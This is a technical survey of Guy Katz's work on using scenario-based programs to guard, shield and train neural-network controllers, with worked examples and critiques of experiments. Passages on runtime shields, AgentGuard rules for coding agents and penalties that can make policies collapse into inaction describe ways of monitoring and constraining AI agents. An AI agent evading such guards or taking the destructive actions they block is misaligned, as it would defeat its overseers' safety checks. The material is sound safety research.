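# Guy Katz on scenario-based programming as a guard for learned systems

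## Scenario-based programming and why Katz applied it to neural networks

Scenario-based programming builds software from small, separate rules called scenarios, which run side by side. Each scenario describes one thing the system should do or must not do. In a neural network, by contrast, a training procedure adjusts many numbers until the outputs are good enough, and nobody writes down the rules. Since 2020 Guy Katz, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has been combining the two, mostly in systems where a network chooses the actions and people want to rule some of them out.

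Katz had worked on scenario-based programming and neural networks separately before that. According to his Young Academy of Europe profile, he received his master's degree in 2012 and his doctorate in 2015, both at the Weizmann Institute of Science under David Harel. Harel's subject was scenario-based programming, which began with live sequence charts, a visual language for describing how a system should behave. Harel then generalised it with Assaf Marron, also at Weizmann, and Gera Weiss of Ben-Gurion University. *Behavioral Programming* (Harel, Marron and Weiss, 2012) gave the standard account, and many later papers use its title as the name for the approach. Katz did not co-write that paper, but he joined the work as a student and was publishing with all three by 2012.

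In 2016 and 2017 Katz worked with Clark Barrett at Stanford University on the formal verification of neural networks, which means using a computer to prove that a property holds for every allowed input or to find an input that breaks it. Their test case was a program for avoiding collisions between aircraft. A network of this type consists of many switches, each on or off, so 300 switches allow 2³⁰⁰ settings, far too many to test one by one. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *The Human Test for Computer-Written Code* (2017), the team found a way to discard settings that cannot occur, which left about a million. Every property they checked held except one, which the program's developers had to fix. Katz joined the Hebrew University in 2018 and published his first paper combining scenarios with networks two years later.

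### How a scenario program runs

A scenario program advances in steps. At the start of a step, every scenario has paused, and each one declares three sets of events: those it requests, those it waits for without requesting, and those it blocks. An event is a named occurrence, such as opening a tap. The program then triggers one event that at least one scenario requests and no scenario blocks. The scenarios that requested that event or were waiting for it run on to their next pause, where they declare new sets. The rest stay paused. When several events qualify, the program chooses one at random, by a fixed priority, or by looking ahead, depending on how the programmer has set it up.

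The usual illustration is a water tank, which Harel, Katz and colleagues (2012) build up in stages in *Non-Intrusive Repair of Reactive Programs*. One scenario waits for a sensor event, WaterLevelLow, and then requests AddHot three times. Three doses per reading turn out to be too little water, so the developers add another scenario that responds to the same event by requesting AddCold three times. With only these two scenarios running, both AddHot and AddCold are requested after a low reading, and nothing blocks either. If the hot scenario has the higher priority, the tank gets three doses of hot water followed by three of cold. With no priorities, the doses may come in any of the 20 possible orders.

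Suppose someone then asks for a steadier temperature. The developers leave the existing code unchanged and add a scenario called Stability, which alternates between two states: waiting for AddHot while blocking AddCold, and waiting for AddCold while blocking AddHot. After the next low reading, the run goes as follows.

| Step | Requested | Blocked | Triggered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | AddHot, AddCold | AddCold | AddHot |
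| 2 | AddHot, AddCold | AddHot | AddCold |
| 3 | AddHot, AddCold | AddCold | AddHot |
| 4 | AddHot, AddCold | AddHot | AddCold |
| 5 | AddHot, AddCold | AddCold | AddHot |
| 6 | AddCold | AddHot | AddCold |

By step 6 the hot scenario has made its three additions and gone back to waiting for the sensor, so only the cold request remains. Priorities no longer matter, because exactly one event can be selected at each step.

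The formal version is short. Harel and colleagues model a scenario as a machine with a finite set of states S, a finite set of events E, a starting state, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and event. Two more functions, R and B, attach to each state the set of events that the scenario requests there and the set that it blocks there. (The full definition also lets a scenario label its states with properties, for the benefit of checking tools.) Waiting needs no set of its own: a scenario waits for an event if that event would move it to a different state. For n scenarios in states s₁ to sₙ, the enabled events are all the requested events minus all the blocked ones:

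Enabled = (R₁(s₁) ∪ … ∪ Rₙ(sₙ)) ∖ (B₁(s₁) ∪ … ∪ Bₙ(sₙ))

Because blocked events are subtracted from requested ones, a single block rules out an event no matter how many scenarios request it. So the tank can never take two doses of hot water in a row while Stability is running. Reading Stability alone is enough to confirm this, whatever the other scenarios request.

Stability guarantees only the order of the doses. It has no access to the temperature, which could still drift if the hot water came in much hotter than expected. It also does not guarantee that the tank gets filled. Without the cold scenario, the tank receives one dose of hot water, after which the only request is AddHot, and Stability blocks it. This is a deadlock, a state in which every requested event is blocked, and whether one occurs depends on all the scenarios together. Harel and colleagues had to build a check for deadlocks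 into their method, since otherwise one could "repair" any program by blocking everything it might do at the start.

Their method already contains most of what Katz later did with networks. A model checker (a tool that explores every reachable state) searches a finished program for runs that violate a required property. For each bad run, the method generates a small new scenario as a patch, so nobody has to open the old code. The patch waits for the events of that run in order, then blocks the last one that the program itself would have requested, so that another pending request goes through instead. Patches may block only events the program controls, not events from the environment. For programs without loops, the paper proves that such a patch changes only runs that begin with the bad sequence.

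### Networks that learn to act

A neural network is a function learned from data. It passes input numbers through layers of simple units to produce an output, and training sets the strength of the connections between the units. In the systems Katz considers here, the input describes a situation and the output selects an action.

Most of these networks come from deep reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the loop in the usual terms. At each time step t the agent, meaning the network under training, observes the state sₜ of its environment and selects an action aₜ. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent gradually learns a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that makes the total of future rewards as large as possible. That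 total, the return, usually counts later rewards for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where R is now the reward and the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1.

The reward is the designers' only means of specifying what the policy should do. If they reward a steady temperature but forget to include that the taps should alternate, nothing trains the agent to alternate them. Even if they manage to include alternation in the reward, they cannot look inside the finished network to see whether the agent learned to do so.

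### The case for adding rules

Katz's argument starts from that opacity. In *Towards Combining Deep Learning, Verification, and Scenario-Based Programming*, Katz and Elyasaf (2021) point to the growing use of neural networks in safety-critical systems, such as the controllers of autonomous vehicles and drones. Ashrov and Katz (2023), in *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules*, warn that such networks can behave unexpectedly on unfamiliar input. Yerushalmi and colleagues explain that this can happen because an agent may encounter a different distribution of inputs in use than it did in training. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can also cause errors.

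Katz works on verifying neural networks, but he and his co-authors describe formal methods for learned agents as young and limited in the size of system they can handle. Even when a verification tool finds an input on which the network misbehaves, it doesn't show engineers how to fix the fault. In ordinary software they would find the faulty line and rewrite it, but a network has no such line. Retraining takes time and computation, and Yerushalmi and colleagues consider it infeasible to retrain whenever circumstances or requirements change.

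In practice, engineers have often taken the cruder approach of adding override rules, which are hand-written conditions under which another action replaces the network's choice. The DeepRM job scheduler, for example, has such rules. Katz (2020), in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, starts from this practice and objects mainly to its form. The rules tend to be scattered through the code around the network, which makes it hard to tell what they jointly allow. He proposes writing them as scenarios instead.

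The best reason to apply scenario-based programming to neural networks is that scenarios can forbid actions. In the tic-tac-toe program that Harel, Marron and Weiss describe, one scenario keeps requesting all nine squares, in order of preference, without checking which are already taken. Another scenario blocks each square once a player has marked it. Together they produce only legal moves, even though the scenario that proposes the moves doesn't contain the rule against reusing a square. A trained network can replace that scenario, proposing actions while other scenarios block the bad ones without using any information about the network's internals.

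Developers can also add rules one at a time. They found that the same program lost when X took two opposite corners around an O in the centre, so they added a scenario that waits for exactly this sequence and then requests a square on the edge. They changed nothing else. It is less clear how well this works in large systems. When Harel and Katz applied the approach to a web server in *Scaling-Up Behavioral Programming*, they proposed extensions to it, including one for handling time limits.

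Readability is harder to establish than Katz tends to assume in his papers. Stability is plausibly readable, since it takes two lines inside a loop. The most direct test is a controlled experiment with 109 participants, reported by Ashrov, Sturm and colleagues, including Katz, in *A Study on the Comprehensibility of Behavioral Programming Variants* (2025). It compared the classical form of scenario programming with a variant that makes rules depend on context. Participants generally understood the classical form better and were more confident with it, while the variant had advantages for complex behaviour that depends on context. The experiment did not test whether a scenario is easier to read than an ordinary if-statement wrapped around a network, which is the comparison that matters for override rules.

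The last advantage is automated checking. Because scenarios interact only through events, a tool can combine them into one model and search it for violations or deadlocks. A familiar problem is that the number of combined states can become too large to search. The search also covers only the scenarios, not the network. To check the complete system, the tool has to allow for whatever the network might request, which is easy for a rule like "never two hot doses in a row" and much harder for "the tank eventually fills".

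Katz has since made nearly the same case for code that language models write. *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability* (Berzack and Katz, 2025) describes how GPT-4 and later Claude wrote a program for the board game Connect4 one scenario at a time, with a person reviewing each. In one early draft, the human player's scenario calculated where a disc would land, which other scenarios were supposed to do. The developers noticed this and had the model simplify the scenario so that it requested every slot in the chosen column. The finished program beat three existing computer opponents, and the developers proved that it always wins after certain fixed sequences of opening moves. People can read and check this whole program because it is made of scenarios, whereas scenarios added to a neural network that chooses the actions cover only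 what people have thought to write down.

### Guiding and guarding

Katz ran a project with Achiya Elyasaf of Ben-Gurion University, *Guiding and Guarding Deep Learning for Autonomous Vehicles using Scenario-Based Programming*, whose title names two uses for such rules. They report that one line of work used scenarios to inject expert knowledge into a learning system, which then committed "significantly fewer safety violations", and that another added hand-crafted modules to an existing system.

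Suppose a trained network controls the water tank's taps and tries to add hot water twice in a row. The engineers run the Stability scenario alongside the network while it is in use. Stability blocks the second AddHot event, so the tap stays shut and the system has to do something else. The network is unchanged and may well try again a moment later.

To guide the agent, the engineers instead run Stability during training. The agent's second AddHot goes through although Stability forbids it, but either the agent loses some reward or the training procedure counts a violation and tries to keep the total below a limit. After enough training, the policy should seldom add hot water twice in a row. The engineers can then deploy the network without Stability, but nothing in the deployed system will stop a second dose if the policy chooses one.

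Katz's reasons for using scenarios support guarding a network more than guiding its training. Guarding avoids the cost of retraining because it leaves the trained network unchanged, whereas guiding is itself a form of training. A guard also blocks forbidden actions regardless of what the network has observed, while a rule learned in training may not carry over to situations that training didn't include. The advantage of guiding is that a network that has learned a rule can take it into account when planning. A network that is only guarded may keep proposing forbidden actions indefinitely, and something else has to supply an acceptable action each time.

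## Blocking a trained network's actions while it runs

In his 2020 design, Katz defines an override rule as a triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩. P is a condition on the network's input, Q is a condition on its output, and α is the action that replaces the network's choice when both conditions hold. He illustrates this with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two possible actions, y₁ and y₂. The network gives each action a score, and the system takes the action with the higher one. For the input (1, 0) the scores are 1 for y₁ and 0 for y₂, so the system takes y₁. The rule

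⟨x₁ > 0 and x₂ < x₁, true, y₂⟩

changes that to y₂. Here Q is simply "true", so the rule ignores the scores. If Q were "y₂ > 10", the rule would not apply to this input.

To enforce such rules with scenarios, Katz has to make the network part of the scenario program. He represents it as a scenario that waits for an input event and then requests every possible output event. To the other scenarios, any output may follow any input. The program evaluates the actual network only at run time and uses its scores to choose among the requested events. A separate sensor scenario supplies the inputs. By convention, only the network's scenario may request outputs, and no scenario may block an input.

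A guard scenario waits for the input, checks condition P, and blocks the outputs that the rule forbids. The program then triggers the highest-scoring output that no scenario blocks. In the toy example, the guard blocks y₁, so the program can only trigger y₂, the one other output. In a larger system, a guard can block a few outputs and leave the choice among the rest to the network's scores. If the guards together block every output, the program deadlocks and stops.

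Real inputs are usually numbers that can take endlessly many values, so Katz lets events carry values that scenarios can test. One scenario might request a whole number of at least 5 while another blocks everything from 7 up. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, then picks 5 or 6.

### DeepRM and Custard

Katz tried the design on two existing systems. DeepRM assigns computing resources to jobs waiting in a queue, and its network sometimes picks a queue slot that has no job in it. DeepRM's developers had already added code that changes such a choice to "pass", meaning that no job gets resources in that round. Katz assumes a queue of five slots. Outputs y₁ to y₅ each give resources to the job in the slot with the same number, and y₀ means pass. After every input, the guard checks which slots are empty and blocks the matching outputs. It cannot cause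 a deadlock by itself because it never blocks y₀.

The two rules differ slightly. Suppose only slots 2 and 4 hold jobs, and the network scores y₃ highest and y₄ next. The developers' code would pass, while Katz's guard blocks y₁, y₃ and y₅, so the program gives resources to the job in slot 4. That looks like an improvement, but Katz doesn't compare the two rules.

Custard, the other system, controls how fast a computer sends data over a network. If conditions stay steady, Custard may keep the same sending rate forever without ever detecting unused bandwidth. The fault is that it never takes a useful action, not that it takes a wrong one, and blocking can only prevent actions.

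Katz limits repetition, which replaces "eventually" with a deadline. After ten rounds in a row with identical inputs and outputs, his guard blocks that output once, forcing the program to choose another. He also mentions a version without a counter that blocks the current output at random with a small probability in each round. If that probability is 1%, the chance that the guard has not blocked any output after k rounds is 0.99ᵏ, which is about 0.7% after 500 rounds and approaches zero as k grows.

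The Custard guard forces a different rate, which may not be a higher one. If the network's second choice is a lower rate, the guard worsens performance for that round and still doesn't test for spare bandwidth. To force an increase, it would have to block every rate at or below the current one. The counter also restarts whenever any input changes. Measurements of throughput and delay on a live network seldom repeat exactly, so a usable version would probably need to tolerate small changes. Katz presents the guard as a simplification and suggests that in practice it might apply only when network conditions are steady and good.

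These demonstrations show that developers can write such rules as short C++ scenarios. They don't measure any gain in safety or performance. Katz doesn't report how often the guards intervene, whether DeepRM completes more jobs, or whether Custard finds more bandwidth. An extended version, *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Scenario-Based Guard Rules* (Katz, 2021), adds another case study and covers recurrent networks, whose outputs depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one.

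### When two rules clash

Two sensible rules can also conflict in Katz's toy network. Suppose one developer writes the rule above, the input rule, which blocks y₁ whenever x₁ is positive and x₂ is smaller than x₁. Another developer worries that the network might choose y₂ forever, and adds a repeat rule that blocks y₂ once after three y₂ events in a row. Together, the rules can halt the system if the sensors keep reporting (2, 1).

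| Round | y₂ events in a row so far | Blocked by the input rule | Blocked by the repeat rule | Triggered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | y₁ | none | y₂ |
| 2 | 1 | y₁ | none | y₂ |
| 3 | 2 | y₁ | none | y₂ |
| 4 | 3 | y₁ | y₂ | nothing |

The deadlock comes in the fourth round. (Katz's text speaks of three inputs, but the repeat rule as he defines it starts blocking only after the third y₂.)

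Three rounds of the input (0, 1) followed by a single (2, 1) end the same way as (2, 1) throughout, because the toy network selects y₂ for (0, 1) anyway. A developer who tests each rule separately would find nothing wrong with either.

A model checker can find the clash before anyone uses the system. The search is small for these two rules, because the checker only has to track whether the input satisfies the condition and how many y₂ events have just occurred. If it finds a deadlock, it returns the sequence of events that leads to it. The developers can then change a rule, perhaps by suspending the repeat rule while the input rule applies, and run the check again. Katz recommends running the check each time someone adds a rule.

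Because the model lets the network request any output after any input, the check does not depend on the network's weights and stays valid if someone retrains the network. However, it may report a deadlock that the actual network would never reach, since getting there might require outputs the network would never request.

### Aurora and the Turtlebot3

Ashrov and Katz applied guards to two more systems and measured some of their effects. Aurora, like Custard, is a congestion controller. After each time interval, its network receives traffic statistics and sets the sending rate for the next interval. Without retraining the network, Ashrov and Katz wanted to add a "scavenger" mode, in which Aurora gives up bandwidth when other traffic needs it and takes it back later.

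One scenario monitors the connection and signals when to yield and when to recover. Another lowers the sending rate, either at once to a fixed value or gradually, and a third restores it. In the simulator, Aurora's sending rate followed the trained network's output until the signal to yield, dropped to the fixed value, and climbed again after the signal to recover. A competing protocol on the same connection sent more data while Aurora was yielding. Ashrov and Katz speculate that the yielding made this possible, which is plausible. The trial demonstrates a new behaviour and has little to do with safety.

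The Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot, has to reach a target without a map, using lidar sensors that measure distance with laser beams. Its network outputs a probability for each of three actions, for example 0.2 for moving forward, 0.5 for turning left and 0.3 for turning right, and the program picks an action at random using those probabilities. If that action is blocked, the program draws again. If a guard blocks the forward move in this example, the chance of a left turn rises to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, and the chance of a right turn rises to 37.5%.

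Ashrov and Katz wrote two guards for the robot. One blocks the forward move when the forward-facing lidar reads less than 0.22, the distance at which they say a collision would follow. They wrote the other after seeing that the weaker agents often collided when the random draw had picked a low-probability action. This guard treats an action's probability as the network's confidence and accepts the action only if that probability exceeds a threshold.

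For the experiment they trained a set of agents using a technique that Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues developed in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (2022). The agents' success rates ranged from 4% to 96%. Each agent tried to solve a simulated maze from 100 random starting points, first without the confidence guard and then with it. With the guard on, the agents collided considerably less and reached the target more often. The reduction in collisions was smaller for agents that were already good. Successful runs also took fewer steps on average, but the two averages cover different sets of runs because the guard changes which runs succeed.

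This is the best evidence in Katz's guarding work that a guard can make a learned system safer in practice, but the confidence rule is a rather unusual guard. It doesn't mention obstacles, and it reduces collisions only because this network's low-probability actions tend to be bad. Always taking the most probable action could have a similar effect without any scenarios, but Ashrov and Katz don't test that. They also give no collision figures for the obstacle guard, which is the one that resembles a safety rule.

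### Reacting within the same step

Both case studies ran into a limit of ordinary scenarios. Scenarios declare their blocks before the program selects an event, so a guard must set its blocks without access to the network's upcoming choice. It can still enforce "never move forward when the way is blocked", which depends only on the input, but not "halve whatever rate the network picks", because forcing x/2 requires the rate x. Katz's original triple allowed for a condition on the output, but blocking alone could not enforce most such conditions.

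Ashrov and Katz first worked around this with proxy events. The network's scenario triggers its usual event with the chosen rate. The guard waits for that event, changes the rate, and requests a new event carrying the changed rate. Every scenario that used to wait for the original event has to wait for the new one instead. The Aurora guard that restores the rate needed another proxy event, plus a block to settle which of the two guards prevailed. Adding a rule therefore means editing existing ones, which defeats much of the purpose of scenarios. The system also can't run without the guard, even when there is nothing to override.

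Their proposed solution is the modifier scenario, which acts after the others have declared their events but before the program triggers one. It has a function f that takes the modifier's current state, the set R of requested events and the set B of blocked events, and returns the event to trigger:

e = f(q, R, B)

where q is the state. An override rule then becomes ⟨P, Q, f⟩, with f mapping the network's proposed output to a replacement. For Aurora, a single modifier scenario can replace both guards and their proxy events. In normal mode it returns the network's rate unchanged, and in yield mode it returns a lower one. For the robot, it can look at all the requested actions with their probabilities and draw only from those above the threshold. If no action is above it, the modifier can lower the threshold. That can easily happen, because with three actions the largest probability may be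 as low as one third.

The modifier makes programs tidier but gives up some of the simplicity that made scenarios attractive. It may select an event that no scenario requested. It must not select a blocked event, but Ashrov and Katz impose this rule as a convention, so someone has to check that each modifier follows it. Their formal definition allows only one modifier, although they say that a collection of scenarios could implement it. Their experiments used the proxy events, and they left adding modifiers to the existing programming packages for future work.

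### What a guard guarantees

A guard guarantees that the program will not carry out the forward move it blocks, but this does not guarantee that there will be no collisions, which is what people care about.

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, studied the same type of robot, with seven lidar beams spaced 30° apart. They point out that it can hit an obstacle slightly to one side, just outside the front beam's field of detection. A guard that checked only the front beam would allow that move. Developers can extend the rule to the neighbouring beams if they anticipate the problem. Even then, beams 30° apart are about half a metre from each other at a distance of one metre, so a thin post could stand between them undetected.

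Amir and colleagues also describe a robot that alternates between right and left turns forever, so it never reaches its destination. The robot can do this without breaking the obstacle guard's rule, which only blocks the forward move. The guard could even cause the loop if it leaves the robot with only turns to choose from.

Critics of hard-coded shields object that the rules depend on prior knowledge and can make a system over-cautious. The figure of 0.22 is right only for a robot of a certain size that moves a certain distance per step, so choosing it required knowing both. A larger safety distance would prevent more collisions, but it would also keep the robot out of corridors it could pass through safely. Developers who aren't sure where the danger begins will tend to choose a larger one.

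Katz thinks the network would still be needed however many rules were added, because rules mostly forbid particular actions and leave the network to choose among the others. This is convincing for DeepRM, where the guard removes empty slots and the network does the scheduling. It is less convincing for Aurora in yield mode, where the guard replaces the network's rate with a fixed number. The more the rules replace actions instead of forbidding them, the more the system's performance depends on the quality of the rules.

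### Shields generated from a specification

Since 2024 Katz has also worked on shields that a computer generates. Developers write the required property in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next", and a synthesis program constructs a component that enforces it. The program treats the problem as a game in which, each round, the environment picks an input and the system picks an output. The system wins if the property holds forever. The shield permits only outputs after which the system can still win, whatever inputs the environment picks.

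Unlike a set of hand-written guards, the shield takes future rounds into account. Given the input rule and the repeat rule as one specification, the synthesis program would report that no shield exists, because the environment can force a violation by supplying (2, 1) four times. If the input rule's condition can never hold in two consecutive rounds, a shield does exist. After two y₂ events, it blocks a third unless the input rule requires one, so that y₂ remains available if the condition holds in the next round. The hand-written rules would allow the third y₂ and could then deadlock.

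Earlier shields mostly handled yes-or-no conditions. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to numbers in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*. Their running example has an input x, an output y and two requirements: if x is below 10, the next y must exceed 9, and if x is at least 10, the current y must not exceed x. Suppose x is 5 and then 10, and the network outputs 11 in the second round. The first input means that y must now exceed 9, and the second means that it can be at most 10, so the shield replaces 11 with 10, the only whole number that fits. They prove that a system with such a shield always satisfies the specification, whatever network it contains. On 13 specifications from earlier work, computing an output took about 0.16 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.56 for the older method.

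Shields can also be over-cautious. Rodríguez and colleagues describe some of their own as "too intrusive". These shields compare the network's output with the strategy of one particular controller, and may replace an output that breaks no rule because the controller would have made a different kind of move. Another construction keeps every winning move and so intervenes less, but it takes longer to compute. The shield can also choose the permitted value closest to the one the network proposed, which limits how much each correction changes.

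In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) provide the measurements that Katz's first guarding paper lacks. They trained more than 250 agents to steer around obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world and examined the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but formal verification found inputs that would make each of them collide. In a further comparison, the agents collided at rates between 0.21% and 0.62% without a shield and never with one. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but it had to check all of them, so computing took 31 to 40 times as long as with the network alone.

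To reduce the shield's computing time, Corsi and colleagues first divide the space of possible inputs into regions and use Marabou, a verification tool that Katz helped to develop, to prove that the network is safe in some of them. The shield then runs only in the others. It was active for 29% to 45% of the steps, and total computing time fell to between 13 and 22 times that of the network alone. The team ran the proofs once per agent, before use, which took about two hours. The reduction was sometimes larger in a robot navigation task, but there the team replaced the proofs with a statistical estimate of which regions were safe, so the shielded network no longer had a full safety guarantee.

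Generating a shield automatically still requires prior knowledge. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a model of how the environment behaves and someone who can state the requirements in logic, and that the shield may not choose the best of the safe actions. Generating a shield is therefore a better way to work out what a set of rules implies than writing guards by hand, but it doesn't make a missing rule any easier to find.

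Two papers from 2026 continue work on both problems. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* deals with environments whose behaviour is partly uncertain, and defines a "non-blocking" shield as one where every permitted choice leads to a situation that again has a permitted choice. This is freedom from deadlock under every transition the uncertainty allows. *AgentGuard* derives the missing rules from past runs of coding agents in which something went wrong. Its rules resemble Katz's triples. Each specifies when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. *AgentGuard* also checks for rules that prescribe different responses to the same action. Katz's two clashing rules would probably pass this check, because one forbids y₁ and the other forbids y₂, and they clash only when both apply in the same round.

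## Penalising broken rules during training, and where the rules come from

A guarded network may keep proposing forbidden actions, so Raz Yerushalmi and colleagues tried to make such proposals rarer by running the scenarios during training. According to the conference page for *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Executable Specifications* (2023), Yerushalmi, the lead author, had spent about 30 years developing modelling tools for engineers and was doing a doctorate under Harel and Katz.

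### How a scenario changes the reward

The developers first match each of the agent's possible actions to one event in the scenario program. Each training step then goes as follows.

1. The agent selects an action aₜ.
2. The environment carries out the action, moves to a new state and computes a candidate reward R̃ₜ.
3. The scenarios receive the same action as an event and move to their next states.
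4. If a scenario was blocking that event when the agent chose it, the training program changes the reward.
5. The agent receives the resulting reward Rₜ and learns from it.

The rule for the reward is

Rₜ = αR̃ₜ − Δ, if a scenario was blocking aₜ

Rₜ = R̃ₜ, otherwise

where α is a constant between −1 and 1, and Δ is a fixed deduction of zero or more. If the candidate reward is 2, α is 0.5 and Δ is 3, a blocked action earns 0.5 × 2 − 3 = −2.

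An ordinary scenario program prevents a blocked action, but here the environment carries it out before the penalty is applied. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would already have hit the wall. After training, nothing stops a forbidden action unless the developers add a guard, as Ashrov and Katz did for Aurora after it had been trained.

To build this, Yerushalmi and colleagues connected BPpy, a Python package for scenario programming, to Gym, a widely used toolkit for training agents. When no event is left to trigger, their version of BPpy waits for the agent's next action instead of stopping. It then checks whether any scenario blocks that action and passes the result to Gym.

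In the water tank, an agent that adds hot water twice in a row receives a penalty and Stability does not advance, so a third hot dose brings another penalty. Stability also starts out blocking AddCold, so an agent whose first dose is cold receives a penalty without having repeated anything. This initial block only determined which dose came first in the original program, but in training it creates a small false signal, and the developers would do better to allow either dose first.

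The scenarios in this version receive the agent's actions but no information about the environment, so they can't express "do not move forward when the way is blocked". Yerushalmi and colleagues leave that to future work. The agent also doesn't receive the scenarios' states. A rule against repetition depends on what the agent did a step or two ago, and if the agent's input doesn't include that, the agent can avoid the penalty only by taking the action less often in general.

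Conflicting rules also have a different effect in training. When two guards together block every action, the program stops and somebody notices. During training, the agent still acts and receives the penalty. If α is 0, every action in that situation earns exactly −Δ, so the immediate reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one over another. Training continues, and the conflict can go unnoticed. Checking the scenarios for deadlocks beforehand would find these situations too.

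The penalty is also the same whether one scenario or five block the action, and whether the action is slightly or extremely undesirable. Yerushalmi and colleagues planned to let scenarios make that distinction. A follow-up, *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Based Modeling* (Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, 2023), presents the method as a way to impose several constraints at once, again with congestion control as the case study.

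### Limiting Aurora's rate increases

Aurora's developers had asked whether their agent could learn to "play well" with other protocols on the same connection. Yerushalmi and colleagues wanted to keep the agent from becoming a "bandwidth hog" that repeatedly raises its sending rate at other senders' expense. They wrote one scenario that tracks whether the agent raises, lowers or keeps its rate, and that forbids a third increase in a row. Then they trained one agent in the original way and another with the scenario, leaving Aurora's other settings the same.

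The agent trained without the rule violated it 35 to 45 times in each 400-step training episode, or in about 9–11% of steps. The agent trained with the rule violated it once or twice per episode, or in about 0.34% of steps on average. Both ended up with similar rewards, but the agent without the rule reached a good policy after about 3,000 epochs (rounds of training), while the agent with the rule needed about 40,000.

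For comparison, an agent that tossed a coin at every step to decide whether to raise or lower its rate would make a third or later increase in a row on one step in eight, or 12.5%. So the original Aurora wasn't especially greedy by this measure. Routine adjustment often breaks the rule, which may partly explain why learning to obey it took so long. The straight line that Yerushalmi and colleagues fitted to the second agent's violations starts at only about 2.2 per episode. That suggests the agent learned the rule early and spent most of the extra time learning to do its job within it, although a line fitted to a long run can hide a high number of violations at the start.

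All of these violation counts come from training one agent of each kind. Yerushalmi and colleagues don't report a test under network conditions the agents had not encountered, where a learned rule is most likely to fail. They also didn't measure fairness itself, for example by giving Aurora a competitor and recording how much bandwidth each got.

The difference matters because an agent can obey this rule and still take more than its fair share of bandwidth. An agent that repeatedly raises its sending rate by 10% for two steps and then holds it steady for one never makes three increases in a row, but after 30 steps it is sending nearly seven times as fast.

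### Setting the penalty

Yerushalmi and colleagues report that they chose α = 0 and Δ = −4.5 by experiment. The value of Δ can't be right as written, because their formula requires it to be zero or more, and a negative value turns the penalty into a bonus (0 × R̃ₜ − (−4.5) = +4.5). An agent trained that way should have learned to raise its rate constantly, but theirs learned the opposite. They almost certainly mean that a forbidden action earned −4.5, so Δ was 4.5.

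Even with the sign corrected, α = 0 is a slightly odd choice, because it erases bad candidate rewards along with good ones. Aurora loses reward for delays and lost packets. If an increase overloads the connection so badly that the candidate reward is −10, a forbidden increase earns −4.5 and comes out better than an allowed one. In general, the formula lowers the reward only when

Δ > −(1 − α)R̃ₜ

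With α = 1, any positive Δ is a real penalty. Yerushalmi and colleagues don't say how often candidate rewards fell below −4.5, so this may have made little difference.

The printed code also doesn't match the text. According to the text, the scenario blocks a further increase after two in a row, but the code adds the block only after the third, so the first penalty falls on the fourth. The table assumes a candidate reward of 2 at every step and a corrected penalty.

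| Step | Action | Reward under the rule in the text | Reward under the printed code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Increase | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Increase | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Increase | −4.5 | 2 |
| 4 | Increase | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 5 | Keep | 2 | 2 |

Comparing the counter with k − 2 instead of k − 1 would fix the error. If the experiment used the code as printed, the agent could make exactly three increases in a row without a penalty, and those would still count as violations in the results. The very low violation rate makes it more likely that the experiment used a correct version, but doesn't prove it.

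Training was sensitive to the size of the penalty. With deductions below 2, the agent failed to follow the rule, and with deductions of 10 or more it had trouble learning its main task. Yerushalmi and colleagues don't explain this in detail, but a small penalty probably fails because the agent can still gain by breaking the rule. If it expects to gain 3 from a forbidden increase, it should accept a deduction of 2 but not one of 4.5. A large penalty probably causes trouble early in training, when the agent breaks the rule by accident. For the coin-tossing agent, a deduction of 10 would average 1.25 per step, which could obscure the smaller differences in reward that teach it to use the connection well. The easiest way to avoid such a penalty is to rarely raise the rate.

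*RLVP* (2026) describes the same danger of policies that "collapse into inaction" and gives design rules for avoiding it. A penalty should target a specific bad action that a machine can check, such as running a destructive command, and the reward for completing the task should remain the main signal. The penalty should never target a lack of progress, because the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps. The limit on Aurora's increases follows these rules, but a penalty on Custard for failing to look for spare bandwidth would not, because it would punish an omission.

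For omissions, it makes more sense to reward the missing action. Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues, including Katz, do something like this in *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In their pancake-making program, one scenario requests blueberries and another can block them because of the state of the batter. If the mixtures are added in the wrong order, the blueberries stay blocked to the end. The requirement that blueberries must eventually go in is awkward to write as a scenario, so they let scenarios attach rewards to their declarations and use reinforcement learning to handle it. Another way to avoid deciding how heavily to penalise violations is to keep them out of the reward and count them separately, as Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues later did in *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming*.

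### Learning a rule from examples

All of this assumes that somebody can state the rule. Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, argue that engineers can often recognise a bad action without being able to say precisely what makes it bad. They start with a trained network and record what it does. People label pairs of situations and the network's chosen actions as desirable or undesirable. A standard algorithm uses these labelled pairs to learn a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in one of the two labels. The engineers read the tree, correct it if needed, and train the network again with a lower reward whenever the tree labels an action undesirable.

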